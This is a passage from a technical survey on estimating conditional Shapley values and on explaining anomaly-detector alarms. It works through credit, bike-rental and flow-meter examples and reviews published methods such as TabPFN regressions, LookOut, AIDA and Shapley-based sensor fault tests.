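*A Comparative Study of Methods for Estimating Conditional Shapley Values* (Olsen, Glad and colleagues, 2023) compares these families on simulated and real data. It recommends a Gaussian or similar method when that method's assumptions are nearly correct, and otherwise either a generative method, such as trees or an autoencoder, or a regression of the same form as the model being explained. Regressions usually take long to train but then explain cases quickly, while the drawing methods tend to train quickly and explain slowly. Regression may therefore suit a bank that explains every loan decision better than an auditor with ten cases.

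### Scoring an estimate when the true values are unknown

Nobody knows the true conditional values for real data, but the analyst can still compare estimators with the criterion

MSE_v = average of [f(x_i) − v̂(S, x_i)]² over subsets S and cases i,

where v̂ is the estimated value function. The conditional average minimises this error, so a better estimate of it gets a lower score.

In the credit example, when only the rent is known, the correct estimate is 0.9 times the rent, which has a squared error of 0.19. An analyst who used 0.8 times the rent would get 0.20. The extra 0.01 is the estimation error, and the 0.19 is uncertainty that no estimator can remove. With real data the analyst sees only the total of 0.20, so they can use the criterion to rank estimators but not to tell how close the best one is to the truth.

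Jullum and colleagues point out another weakness of the criterion. It scores v(S) rather than the Shapley values, and errors in v(S) for different subsets may cancel out when the formula combines them. In 2023 simulations by Olsen and colleagues, however, estimators with lower scores generally also had more accurate Shapley values.

The score should come from held-out cases, because a regression that memorised its training data would otherwise get a perfect score of zero. Calculating the score separately for small and large subsets also helps, since an estimator that does well on one may do badly on the other. The criterion's target is the conditional average, so a bad score for the marginal rule isn't a reason to reject that rule for a marginal explanation.

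Jullum and colleagues demonstrate the criterion on a boosted-tree model that predicts daily bike rentals from seven features. They trained the model on 80 per cent of 731 days and explained its predictions for the other 146. With 40 of the 128 subsets, conditional trees took 9.8 seconds and scored 1,169,051, clearly better than the marginal rule. The square root of this score is about 1,080 rentals, compared with an average of 4,537 rentals per day.

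The researchers also combined the features into three groups, for time, temperature and weather, and used boosted trees for the regression. Tuning the number of trees improved the score from 1,392,003 to 1,367,885 but raised the running time from 2.6 to 6.9 seconds. The standard deviation of each score was more than 92,000, so the improvement could easily be due to chance. Neither score is comparable with the one for conditional trees, which averages over different subsets.

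The package also prints a standard deviation for each Shapley value. For the third day in the bike example, temperature gets −550 with a standard deviation of 493. The standard deviation measures only the uncertainty from sampling 40 subsets. It would fall to zero if the analyst used all 128, even if the estimator were badly wrong.

### Tabular foundation models

A tabular foundation model is a neural network pretrained to make predictions on new tables without retraining. The user gives it some rows with known answers and some without, and it predicts the missing answers. This removes the main obstacle to separate regressions, the time needed to train thousands of models.

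*Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models*, published in February 2026, tests this idea with TabPFN, a model pretrained on more than 100 million artificial tables. For each subset, the researchers gave TabPFN the known columns and the predictions of the model being explained.

The researchers began with simulated data, where they could calculate the true Shapley values. The data had eight normally distributed features, with correlations of up to 0.9 between neighbours, and the outcome followed a smooth model with interactions. They used 1,000 cases for training and explained another 250. Gaussian and similar methods did best, as expected, since their assumptions were correct, but did notably worse on non-normal data. TabPFN was the best of the regression methods. By default it averages eight predictions from slightly altered inputs, but a single prediction was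 about as accurate and cut the total time from 210 to 64 seconds.

The researchers then used five real data sets and the same models and competing methods as Olsen and colleagues in 2023. The table shows MSE_v, where lower is better. The last two columns give the best result among several methods or settings.

| Data and number of features | Marginal rule | Best earlier method | TabPFN, separate regressions |
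|---|---|---|---|
| Abalone, 7 | 8.679 | 1.169 (projection pursuit regression) | 1.135 |
| Abalone with a category, 8 | 9.144 | 1.180 (variational autoencoder) | 1.142 |
| Diabetes, 10 | 0.196 | 0.126 (linear regression) | 0.125 |
| Wine, 11 | 0.145 | 0.071 (random forest) | 0.129 |
| Adult census data, 14 | 0.041 | 0.026 (boosted trees) | 0.029 |

The measurements of abalones (sea snails) have an average correlation of 0.89, which explains why the marginal rule estimates the conditional average so poorly there. On the version of the data with a categorical feature, TabPFN took about 4 minutes and the autoencoder almost 12 hours. Conditional trees took 19 minutes but scored 1.424. The times are only roughly comparable because TabPFN ran on a graphics processor and the other methods ran on ordinary processors.

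The diabetes result shows that a large network is sometimes unnecessary. The model being explained was linear, and linear regressions came within 0.001 of TabPFN's score in about two seconds, while TabPFN took more than 12 minutes.

The researchers describe TabPFN as only slightly worse than tree-based methods on the wine and census data, where the models being explained are made of trees and their output changes in jumps. This is fair for the census data, where TabPFN took three days compared with 35, but it understates the gap for wine. TabPFN's best score on wine was nearly twice the random forest's, and some of its settings scored 0.144 or 0.145, no better than the marginal rule. A tree-based regression is still worth trying when the model being explained is tree-based.

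TabPFN also did poorly as a single surrogate for all subsets when the researchers marked the unknown features as missing. They think this is because its pretraining contained few tables with whole columns missing. Adding examples of such gaps to the input helped a lot, but separate regressions were still better overall.

### Comparing estimators and repeating the calculation

An estimator can score well on average and still produce a bad explanation of one case. The analyst can check by explaining the case with two estimators that make different assumptions, such as a copula and conditional trees. If one gives rent an attribution of 0.9 and the other gives it −0.3, the data don't support a firm conclusion about rent. Agreement is some evidence that the explanation is right, but both estimators could miss the same kind of dependence.

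Rerunning one estimator with new random draws is a weaker check. *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* (2026) reports such a test on 79 held-out cases from a diabetes data set with eight features. For both models tested, the most important feature changed between runs less often with conditional trees than with marginal Kernel SHAP, but it still changed in some cases. The two methods used different sample sizes and settings, so the difference may not come from the conditional rule. Stable results can also be wrong. For example, a Gaussian estimator would treat the lamp and its switches as independent in every run.

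Another check is to test the estimators on simulated data that resemble the real data but come from a distribution whose conditional averages are known. Aas and colleagues chose the skewed features in their ten-feature test to resemble the bank data, then used the best estimator from that test on the mortgage customers. The test result is relevant only to the extent that the simulated data resemble the real data.

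### Confidence intervals for conditional importance

In September 2026, Gnasso proposed confidence intervals for conditional Shapley importance, which measures a feature's importance over the whole population rather than for a single prediction. A feature's importance is how much adding it to S reduces the squared error of v(S) as an estimate of the model's output, averaged over all orders in which the features can be added.

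The method splits the data into three parts. For each part, it estimates the dependence between features from the other two, using a Gaussian copula by default. For every case, it samples 30 orders of the features and makes 20 draws for each subset. It then averages the results over all cases and calculates a standard error in the usual way.

Random noise in the draws would inflate the squared errors. If v̂ is correct on average but has a noise variance of 0.1, its squared error is 0.1 too high. Gnasso therefore splits the 20 draws into two halves, calculates the error from each half and multiplies the two errors. The noise in one half is independent of the noise in the other, so it averages out of the product.

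With 500 cases and independent normal features, the 95 per cent intervals contained the true importance in 91 to 96 per cent of simulations. When two features had a correlation of 0.9, this coverage fell to 73 per cent for one and 68 per cent for the other, and more data did not help. Coverage also fell, to 80 and 88 per cent, when two features depended on each other mainly at low values, which a Gaussian copula can't represent. The intervals are therefore least reliable for strongly dependent features, where the choice between marginal and conditional importance matters most. For correlations of about 0.9 or more, Gnasso recommends reporting one importance for the whole group or estimating the standard error by resampling the data.

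Gnasso also applied the same procedure to both the conditional and marginal rules. The model was 2·x1 + x3, which does not use x2, but x2 had a correlation of 0.8 with x1. The true importance of x2 is 1.28 under the conditional rule and 0 under the marginal rule. The conditional intervals excluded zero in all 60 simulations, and the marginal intervals did so in 5 per cent. A feature can therefore have statistically significant conditional importance even if the model does not use it.

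### Whether a poor conditional estimate is worse than a marginal one

A conditional explanation reflects both the model and an estimate of how its features depend on each other. Sarpong and Commey write that such explanations require "an additional model whose own validity must be verified". For tabular data, they recommend using marginal values by default and discussing conditional values when the correlation between features is structural and meaningful.

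In the credit example, if the analyst estimates the correlation as r, the conditional values at (2, 2) are 2 − r for income and r for rent. Two analysts who estimate the correlation as 0.6 and 0.9 will assign rent values of 0.6 and 0.9 for the same applicant and score. The credit model ignores rent, so these values come entirely from the analysts' models of the data. Both analysts get the same marginal values, 2 for income and 0 for rent.

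One reply is that this mixing is intended, because someone who asks what a person's rent reveals about their score is asking about the data as well as the model. Using the marginal value to estimate the conditional one means assuming that r is 0. On the abalone data, that assumption gave a score more than seven times as high as TabPFN's.

Marginal values also depend on how the model extrapolates, which the analyst hasn't checked. For the credit model with the rare extra 10, even a rough conditional estimate would describe an ordinary applicant better than the exact marginal values.

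These replies are convincing for questions about information, but a better estimate of r doesn't help an applicant who wants to know which entries the model uses. The objection also remains strong for unusual cases, which are often the ones people ask about. For example, the data contain few applicants with a high income and a very low rent. The Gaussian formulas will still return a precise-looking answer for such an applicant, and its error will barely affect an average over thousands of ordinary applicants.

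Grouping features can remove much of the difficulty. If income and rent count as one player, the group gets 2 − r + r = 2, whatever the estimate of r. More generally, the marginal and conditional rules agree when strongly dependent features are grouped together and the groups are independent of each other. However, the explanation then no longer separates income from rent.

### What to report

Sarpong and Commey's July 2026 survey includes a ten-item checklist for explanations of single predictions. It covers the model and the exact output explained, the definition of the features, the reference data, the value function, and how the software samples subsets. It also covers which formal conditions the method meets, how large the sampling error is, whether the explanation changes when someone scrambles the model's parameters, how faithful or stable the explanation is, and which known problems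 apply.

Their example is a credit-risk model with 14 features, explained by marginal values with 1,000 reference rows. The entry for dependence gives a correlation of 0.71 between income and debt-to-income ratio. The entry for approximation says there is no sampling error because the calculation for trees is exact. That is true only for the chosen rows, since another 1,000 rows would give slightly different values.

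The checklist has no separate item for the estimator of the conditional distribution or for agreement between the two rules. Both belong in a report when features are dependent. For the applicant with an income and rent of 2, the main entries could be:

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Output | Credit score, in points above the average |
| Value function | Conditional, with marginal values for comparison |
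| Background data | 5,000 applicants from the past year, chosen at random |
| Estimator | Gaussian, with an MSE_v of 0.095 on held-out applicants, against 0.50 for the marginal rule |
| Dependence | Correlation of 0.9 between income and rent |
| Conditional result | Income 1.1, rent 0.9 |
| Marginal result | Income 2, rent 0 |

The last two rows give different values for rent, so the report should add that the model doesn't use rent and that rent's conditional value comes from its correlation with income. If the two results had been close, the choice of rule would have mattered less for this applicant, but the results could still differ for the next one.

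## Explaining why one case is anomalous

An anomaly detector learns what normal data look like and gives each new case an anomaly score, which measures how unusual the case is. An engineer or fraud analyst who receives an alarm needs to know which features make the case unusual. This is the hardest task for marginal views of data, because a case can be ordinary in every feature and every pair of features and unusual only as a whole, as with the unlit lamp whose switches are both down.

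### Three flow meters that disagree

Suppose two pipes join into a third, and each pipe has a flow meter. We express every reading in standard deviations from that meter's average. The first two readings, x1 and x2, are independent and standard normal. The third pipe carries the combined flow, so

x3 = (x1 + x2)/√2 + noise,

where the noise has a standard deviation of 0.1 and dividing by √2 puts x3 on about the same scale as the others. One day the meters read 1, 1 and 0. Both inflows are above average, but the outflow is exactly average.

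The Mahalanobis distance measures how far a case lies from the average, taking into account how much the features vary and how they are correlated. Its square is

D² = (x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ),

where x is the case, μ holds the means and Σ is the covariance matrix. For a single feature, D² is the squared number of standard deviations from the mean. For uncorrelated features, it is the sum of these squares. For correlated features, a departure that breaks the correlation counts for more than one that follows it. If the features are jointly normal, 95 per cent of cases have a D² below a limit that depends only on the number of features.

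| Meters examined | D² | 95 per cent limit |
|---|---|---|
| x1 | 1 | 3.84 |
| x2 | 1 | 3.84 |
| x3 | 0 | 3.84 |
| x1 and x2 | 2.00 | 5.99 |
| x1 and x3 | 1.98 | 5.99 |
| x2 and x3 | 1.98 | 5.99 |
| All three | 202 | 7.81 |

Given only x1, x3 should be about 0.71, give or take 0.71, because the flow in the second pipe is unknown. A reading of 0 is therefore unremarkable. Given x2 as well, x3 should be 1.41, give or take 0.1, so a reading of 0 is 14 standard deviations too low and contributes 200 of the 202.

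### Which meter is wrong

It is tempting to conclude that the third meter is faulty. But the same check gives almost the same answer for the other two:

| Meter | Reading | Expected, given the other two | Standard deviation | Deviations off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x1 | 1 | −0.98 | 0.14 | 14.1 |
| x2 | 1 | −0.98 | 0.14 | 14.1 |
| x3 | 0 | 1.41 | 0.10 | 14.1 |

The conditional view shows that the relation is broken but not which meter is faulty. Correcting any one reading to its expected value brings D² back to about 2, so the data fit all three corrections equally well. All the meters may even be right if the third pipe has a leak.

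Choosing between these explanations requires information beyond the three readings. Maintenance records might show that one meter fails more often than the others. A second meter on the first pipe would also help. Suppose it agrees with x1 to within a standard deviation of 0.1 and also reads 1. If we leave out x1, the remaining three readings have a D² of about 134, so the case is still anomalous. Leaving out x2 or x3 instead reduces D² to about 2. Therefore, if only one meter is faulty, it can't be the first.

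### Choosing pair plots that show the anomalies

Many anomalies are simpler than this one and stand out in a scatterplot, but it is hard to find the right plot among the many possible pairs. *LOOKOUT on Time-Evolving Graphs* (Gupta, Eswaran and colleagues, 2017) proposes an algorithm that picks a few pair plots to explain a whole list of anomalies. The list can come from any detector or from outside reports, such as customer complaints.

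LookOut first scores every anomaly in every pair plot. By default it uses an isolation forest, which splits the data at random and gives a high score to cases that a few splits separate from the rest. The user sets the number of plots, and the algorithm looks for the set that maximises

Σ (highest score of anomaly i in any chosen plot), summed over all the anomalies.

The selection method starts with the plot that has the highest total, then repeatedly adds the plot that raises the total most. In the paper's small example with four anomalies, the first plot has a total of 2.9. The second adds 0.4, mostly from an anomaly that the first shows poorly, while the alternative would add only 0.2. The method always reaches at least 63 per cent of the best possible total.

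Gupta and colleagues tested LookOut on emails among 151 Enron employees, co-authorships of 1.3 million researchers, and an hour of traffic among 2,500 computers. For the email and traffic data, four or five plots were enough to explain 10 to 30 anomalies almost as well as all the plots together. Two plots showed why the Enron executives Jeff Skilling and Kenneth Lay were anomalous. Skilling's longest pause between emails was unusual for the number of people he wrote to, and Lay wrote to unusually many people for the length of time he was active.

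These scores are somewhat inflated because the same type of detector both picked the anomalies and scored the plots. The researchers didn't test whether analysts work faster or better with the plots.

LookOut would fail on the flow meters because the case is ordinary in all three pair plots. The algorithm would still return as many plots as the user asked for, so it helps to check the anomaly's highest score in any plot. If that score is low, the explanation probably involves more than two features.

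### Distance profiles for larger feature sets

*AIDA* (Souto Arias, Oosterlee and Cirillo, 2022) describes the distance profile plot, which works with any number of features. A distance profile is a sorted list of the distances from the case being explained to other cases, with the case itself at zero. The plot stacks several of these profiles as box plots. The top one uses only the most relevant feature, the next uses the two most relevant, and so on.

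If the case lies among the others, the distances start close to zero. A gap opens suddenly when the last feature of a joint anomaly is added. For the flow meters and 1,000 normal records, the nearest record is typically about 0.1 away on any pair of meters, but it is more than 1 away on all three. Distance here is the sum of the absolute differences. Irrelevant features also widen the gap, but gradually, because all distances become more alike as the number of features grows.

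The AIDA detector uses the same profiles. It calculates the average number of random cuts needed to separate the zero from the other distances. If the other distances are 10 and 11, the average is 1 + 1/11, or about 1.1 cuts. If they are 1 and 11, it is 1 + 10/11, or about 1.9. Unusual cases need fewer cuts, and the number of cuts also varies less. The variance worked better as a score than the average in most of the researchers' tests.

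To rank the features for the plot, a companion algorithm called TIX starts with all of them and tries to remove them in random order. It always removes a feature if the anomaly score doesn't fall. If the score falls slightly, it usually removes the feature anyway, with a probability of about 90 per cent for a loss of 1 per cent. The features that stay in longest over many runs rank highest. In a test with 50 features and an anomaly in two of them, TIX always ranked those two first. With a version that didn't tolerate small losses, an analyst following the ranking would have had to check 45 features on average to cover both.

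The researchers also used artificial data sets of 1,000 cases, where each anomaly stands out in only one combination of two to five features. The table shows how many top-ranked features an analyst must check to cover all the relevant ones.

| Features in the data | Two relevant | Three relevant | Four relevant | Five relevant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 2.0 | 3.0 | 4.5 | 11.4 |
| 50 | 2.0 | 3.0 | 8.5 | 17.6 |
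| 100 | 2.0 | 7.6 | 41.0 | 54.1 |

TIX would therefore probably find three disagreeing meters among 50. With five relevant features out of 100, its ranking is still better than a random one, which would require checking about 84 features, but it is too long to be a very useful explanation.

Detection also became less accurate with more features. With 10 features, the best version of AIDA ranked anomalies above normal cases almost without error. With 100, it ranked a random anomaly above a random normal case only 63 to 68 per cent of the time, compared with 56 to 58 per cent for an isolation forest and 50 per cent for guessing. An analyst may never get to explain such anomalies because the detector doesn't flag them.

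### Revealing features one at a time

*Sequential Feature Explanations for Anomaly Detection* (Siddiqui, Fern and colleagues, 2015) evaluates explanations by the effort they require from an analyst. The analyst sees the case's features one at a time until the case looks clearly anomalous. A good explanation orders the features so that this happens early.

The researchers compare four ways of choosing the order, all based on the detector's estimate of probability density, which is low for rare values:

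- Independent marginal sorts the features by their own densities, lowest first.
- Sequential marginal starts with the same feature, then keeps adding the one that makes the joint density of the revealed features lowest.
- Independent dropout removes each feature in turn and ranks first the one whose removal makes the case look most normal.
- Sequential dropout does the same for growing sets of features.

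For the three flow meters, sequential marginal first reveals x1 or x2, each of which has a density of 0.24. Adding the other gives a joint density of 0.06, which is still ordinary. Adding x3 lowers the joint density to about 10⁻⁴⁴.

With more meters, the choice of method matters. Suppose the plant has 20 further meters, all healthy and independent. On average, about six of them read more than one standard deviation from their means, and sequential marginal reveals those before x1 and x2. Independent marginal does worse and leaves x3 until last, because an exactly average reading has the highest density. Independent dropout puts the three disagreeing meters first, since removing any one of them makes the case look normal, while removing a healthy meter doesn't. It would also put the disagreeing meters first if the plant had two separate faults, because removing a disagreeing meter would raise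 the density far more than removing a healthy one, even though the other fault remained.

The published tests nevertheless favour the marginal methods. Siddiqui and colleagues built more than 10,000 benchmarks from seven data sets and simulated an analyst with a collection of random forests, trained on the true labels for every possible subset of features. They counted how many features the analyst needed before its estimate of the chance that the case was normal fell to a threshold between 0.1 and 0.3. The marginal methods were never significantly worse than dropout and were clearly better on four of the seven data sets. On a separate set of about 620,000 network connections, about 4,000 of them attacks, the analyst needed close to one feature on average with the marginal methods.

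The sequential and independent versions performed almost identically, though sequential marginal did slightly better on one data set. Its advantage was often clear, but only when the researchers replaced the detector with the simulated analyst's own probabilities. They recommend sequential marginal overall.

That recommendation is sensible for anomalies that show up in one or two features, which seem to make up most of these benchmarks. With the best possible choice of features, the simulated analyst needed only about one feature for most of the data sets. Such a test includes few anomalies like the one in the flow meters, and human analysts may reach their decisions differently from random forests.

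### Dividing the anomaly score among the features

Another option is to treat the anomaly score as the model's output and calculate its Shapley values. Let D² be the anomaly score for the flow meters. Its average over normal records is 3, the number of features.

The marginal rule does badly here because it creates new anomalies. A reading of 1 is normal for x1, but setting x1 to 1 in every record breaks the relation between the meters in nearly all of them and raises the average score from 3 to 103.

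Under the conditional rule, the expected score is the D² of the known meters plus the number of unknown ones. It stays close to 3 until the last reading is known, then jumps by about 199. Each meter comes last in a third of the orders, so each gets about a third of the jump.

Takeishi and Kawahara (2020), in *On Anomaly Interpretation via Shapley Values*, consider it unrealistic to approximate conditional distributions at an anomaly, because the case usually lies outside the data used to estimate them. They propose a different value function, the lowest anomaly score reachable near the case by changing only the unknown features. If the score stays high whatever values the unknown features take, the known features must be responsible. Without the restriction to nearby values, the lowest score for the flow meters is the D² of the known meters.

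Finding this minimum for every subset takes too long when there are many features. The method therefore solves the problem only with no features fixed and with one feature fixed at a time, then averages those solutions to estimate the solutions for larger subsets. The table shows the Shapley values for the readings 1, 1 and 0.

| How the calculation fills in unknown meters | x1 | x2 | x3 |
|---|---|---|---|
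| Marginal draws | 100 | 100 | −1 |
| Conditional draws | 66.5 | 66.5 | 66.0 |
| Values with the lowest score | 67.5 | 67.5 | 67.0 |
| Values with the lowest score, using the shortcut | 76 | 76 | 50 |

The marginal values attribute the whole anomaly to the first two meters. If the third meter has failed and is stuck at its average, an engineer who follows this explanation will check the two healthy ones. The conditional values and the exact lowest-score values correctly attribute the anomaly to all three readings. The shortcut divides it less evenly, because averaging the solutions for single meters doesn't restore the relation among all three.

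Takeishi and Kawahara tested the shortcut method on six data sets. They took normal cases, shifted one random feature by one to two standard deviations (or flipped it, if it was a yes-or-no feature), and checked how high each explanation ranked that feature. The score is 1 if the feature ranked first, ½ if second, ⅓ if third, and so on. The table gives average scores over 100 trials for a detector based on a mixture of normal distributions.

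| Data | Density of each feature alone | Kernel SHAP | Lowest-score method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thyroid | 0.66 | 0.51 | 0.90 |
| Breast cancer | 0.84 | 0.47 | 0.83 |
| Network attacks | 0.87 | 0.69 | 0.56 |
| Lymphography | 0.34 | 0.78 | 0.83 |
| Musk | 0.06 | 0.25 | 0.95 |
| Arrhythmia | 0.26 | 0.16 | 0.58 |

The lowest-score method was best on four of the six datasets and practically tied on the breast cancer data. On the network data, looking at one feature at a time worked much better. Results with other detectors were more mixed, and with one based on a deep neural network, the lowest-score method scored only 0.04 on the arrhythmia data. The researchers suggest combining several methods.

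The score on the musk data is probably high because the data have 166 features. If many of them are related, a shifted feature is inconsistent with many others, while each healthy feature is inconsistent only with the shifted one. In the flow-meter example, no method could identify the faulty meter because the three meters are linked by a single relation, and a fault in any of them would break it.

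### Telling joint anomalies from simple ones

Ordinary Shapley values can't show whether two features are anomalous separately or only in combination. Let the value function be 1 when the known features reveal the anomaly and 0 otherwise. If either feature reveals it alone, v is 1 for each feature and 1 for the pair. If only the combination reveals it, v is 0 for each feature and 1 for the pair. Both features get a Shapley value of ½ in either situation. The difference

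v({1,2}) − v({1}) − v({2}) + v(∅)

does separate them. It is −1 in the first situation, where the features are redundant, and +1 in the second.

Visser, Fumagalli and colleagues (2025) calculate such interaction terms for isolation forests in *Explaining Outliers using Isolation Forest and Shapley Interactions*. They simulated both situations. In one data set, the normal cases surround the point (1, 0) and the anomalies surround (0, 1), so either feature alone is enough to identify the anomalies. In the other, normal cases also surround (0, 0) and (1, 1), so a value of 0 on the first feature or 1 on the second no longer indicates an anomaly by itself. SHAP and DIFFI, an importance score designed for isolation forests, gave similar results for both data sets. The interaction term was correctly negative in the first and positive in the second.

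The researchers also used 213 glass samples described by their refractive index and eight chemical components. For one class of anomalous glass, earlier work had identified barium and aluminium as the relevant features. The explanations with interactions ranked relevant features above irrelevant ones 96 per cent of the time, compared with 84 per cent for SHAP and 81 per cent for DIFFI. This is encouraging but rests on two features in one class. The researchers also found magnesium highly important for that class, although the earlier work had not identified it as relevant.

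An explanation that stops at pairs can still mislead. For the flow meters, with the exact lowest-score value function, such an explanation gives each pair 99 or 100 and each single meter −32 or −33. These numbers add up to 202, but they make three pairs look strongly anomalous when every pair is normal. Adding the three-way term solves this problem, because that term receives 198 and all the others together receive 4.

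### Tests for a faulty sensor

A maintenance team often needs to decide whether each sensor is faulty. Blum, Fang and Freytag (2025) compare two tests for this in *On Using the Shapley Value for Anomaly Localization*. Their value function v is the negative logarithm of the probability density of the known readings in normal operation, so rare readings score high. One test calls sensor i faulty if its Shapley value exceeds a threshold. The simpler test applies a threshold to v({i}), which uses only that sensor's own reading.

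The researchers prove that the two tests are identical when the sensors are independent. The joint density of independent readings is the product of their separate densities, so its logarithm is the sum of their logarithms. Adding sensor i therefore raises the score by v({i}) regardless of which readings are already known, so the average over all orders is also v({i}). The Shapley test requires extra computation but gives the same result. In 20 million simulated cases, the two tests' error rates matched to every digit reported.

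The Shapley test can be much worse than the simpler test when sensors are correlated. Blum and colleagues simulated two sensors with a standard deviation of 2 and a correlation of 0.8, and added a fault only to sensor 2. The Shapley value of sensor 1 is the average of how surprising its reading is alone and how surprising it is given sensor 2. If sensor 2 wrongly reads 10, the expected reading of sensor 1 is 8, with a standard deviation of 1.2, so a healthy reading of 0 is 6.7 standard deviations too low. As the fault grew, the probability that the Shapley test declared sensor 1 faulty approached 1. The simpler test was unaffected because it ignores sensor 2 when it checks sensor 1.

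This result depends on judging each sensor separately. For readings of 0 and 10, the Shapley values are about 11 for sensor 1 and 24 for sensor 2, apart from a constant shared by both. An engineer who compared them would check the right sensor first. The simpler test can also miss an anomaly, such as flow-meter readings of 1, 1 and 0.

A follow-up, *Statistical Analysis of using the Shapley Value for Sensor Anomaly Localization* (Fang and Blum, 2026), assumes that the type of fault is known. Its value function compares how likely the readings are with the fault and without it. The two tests are again identical for independent sensors. For two correlated sensors where only the first can fail, the paper proves that the tests differ and that the Shapley test makes fewer errors when the correlation is close to 1.

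With the same two sensors and a fault that adds 3 to sensor 1 half of the time, the simpler test is wrong in 22.7 per cent of cases and the Shapley test in 11.9 per cent. Sensor 2 is working correctly, so its reading is good evidence of what sensor 1 should read. In the 2025 simulation, sensor 2 was faulty and the correlation between the sensors did harm. Whether the Shapley test helps therefore depends on whether the engineer can trust the other sensors.

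Fang and Blum also state that the Shapley test is worse when the correlation is close to −1, but this can't be right for their set-up. Reversing the sign of sensor 2's readings turns a correlation of −0.9 into 0.9 and leaves both error rates unchanged, so the Shapley test must have the same advantage in both cases.

### Asking whether one value fits the rest

If sensor 2 is known to be healthy, an even better test is to predict sensor 1's reading from sensor 2's and compare the prediction with the actual reading. With the same fault, this test is wrong in 10.6 per cent of cases, the lowest rate possible. The Shapley test does slightly worse because it averages this comparison with one that ignores sensor 2.

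Conditional anomaly detection checks whether a chosen value is unusual given the rest. One way to do this is to predict the value from the others and compare the prediction with the actual value. *Conditional Anomaly Detection with Soft Harmonic Functions* (Valko, Kveton and colleagues, 2011) applies conditional anomaly detection to medical records to find unusual decisions about patients.

Suppose half of all patients in a hospital receive a drug, so neither giving nor withholding it is unusual. If 98 per cent of patients with a particular set of test results receive it, however, withholding it from one of them is unusual enough to review. The anomaly score is the estimated probability, given the patient's condition, of a decision other than the one made. In this case it is 0.98.

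The user has to choose the target in advance and trust the other values, which serve as context. This makes sense for a hospital that wants to review its doctors' decisions. But if a test result is wrong, a correct decision can look anomalous. With the flow meters, each reading would be flagged when it was the target, so the method wouldn't show which meter to repair.

Valko and colleagues address two kinds of points that can cause false alarms. Fringe points lie at the edge of their own group and look unlikely for that reason alone. Isolated points lie far from all other cases, so there is little evidence about what would be normal for them. A simple method might still compare an isolated patient with the nearest others, however different they are, and flag the decision with high confidence.

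Their method links similar cases in a network, with stronger links between closer cases. Each decision counts as +1 or −1, and these values spread along the links to give every case an expected value. The anomaly score is the difference between the actual and expected values. The researchers also link every case weakly to an extra point with the value 0. Suppose this link has a strength of 0.1, and a patient's decision is +1 while all the neighbours have −1. If the links to the neighbours have a total strength of 1, their influence gives an expected value of −1/1.1, or −0.91, and a score of 1.91. For an isolated patient whose links add up to 0.001, the expected value is about −0.01 and the score is 1.01. (This leaves out the patient's own influence on the expected value.)

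The extra point keeps isolated cases from ranking among the strongest anomalies, but it adds no evidence about whether they are anomalous. If an operator shut a valve after seeing flow-meter readings of 1, 1 and 0, past records could not show whether that response was unusual, because no normal record contains similar readings.
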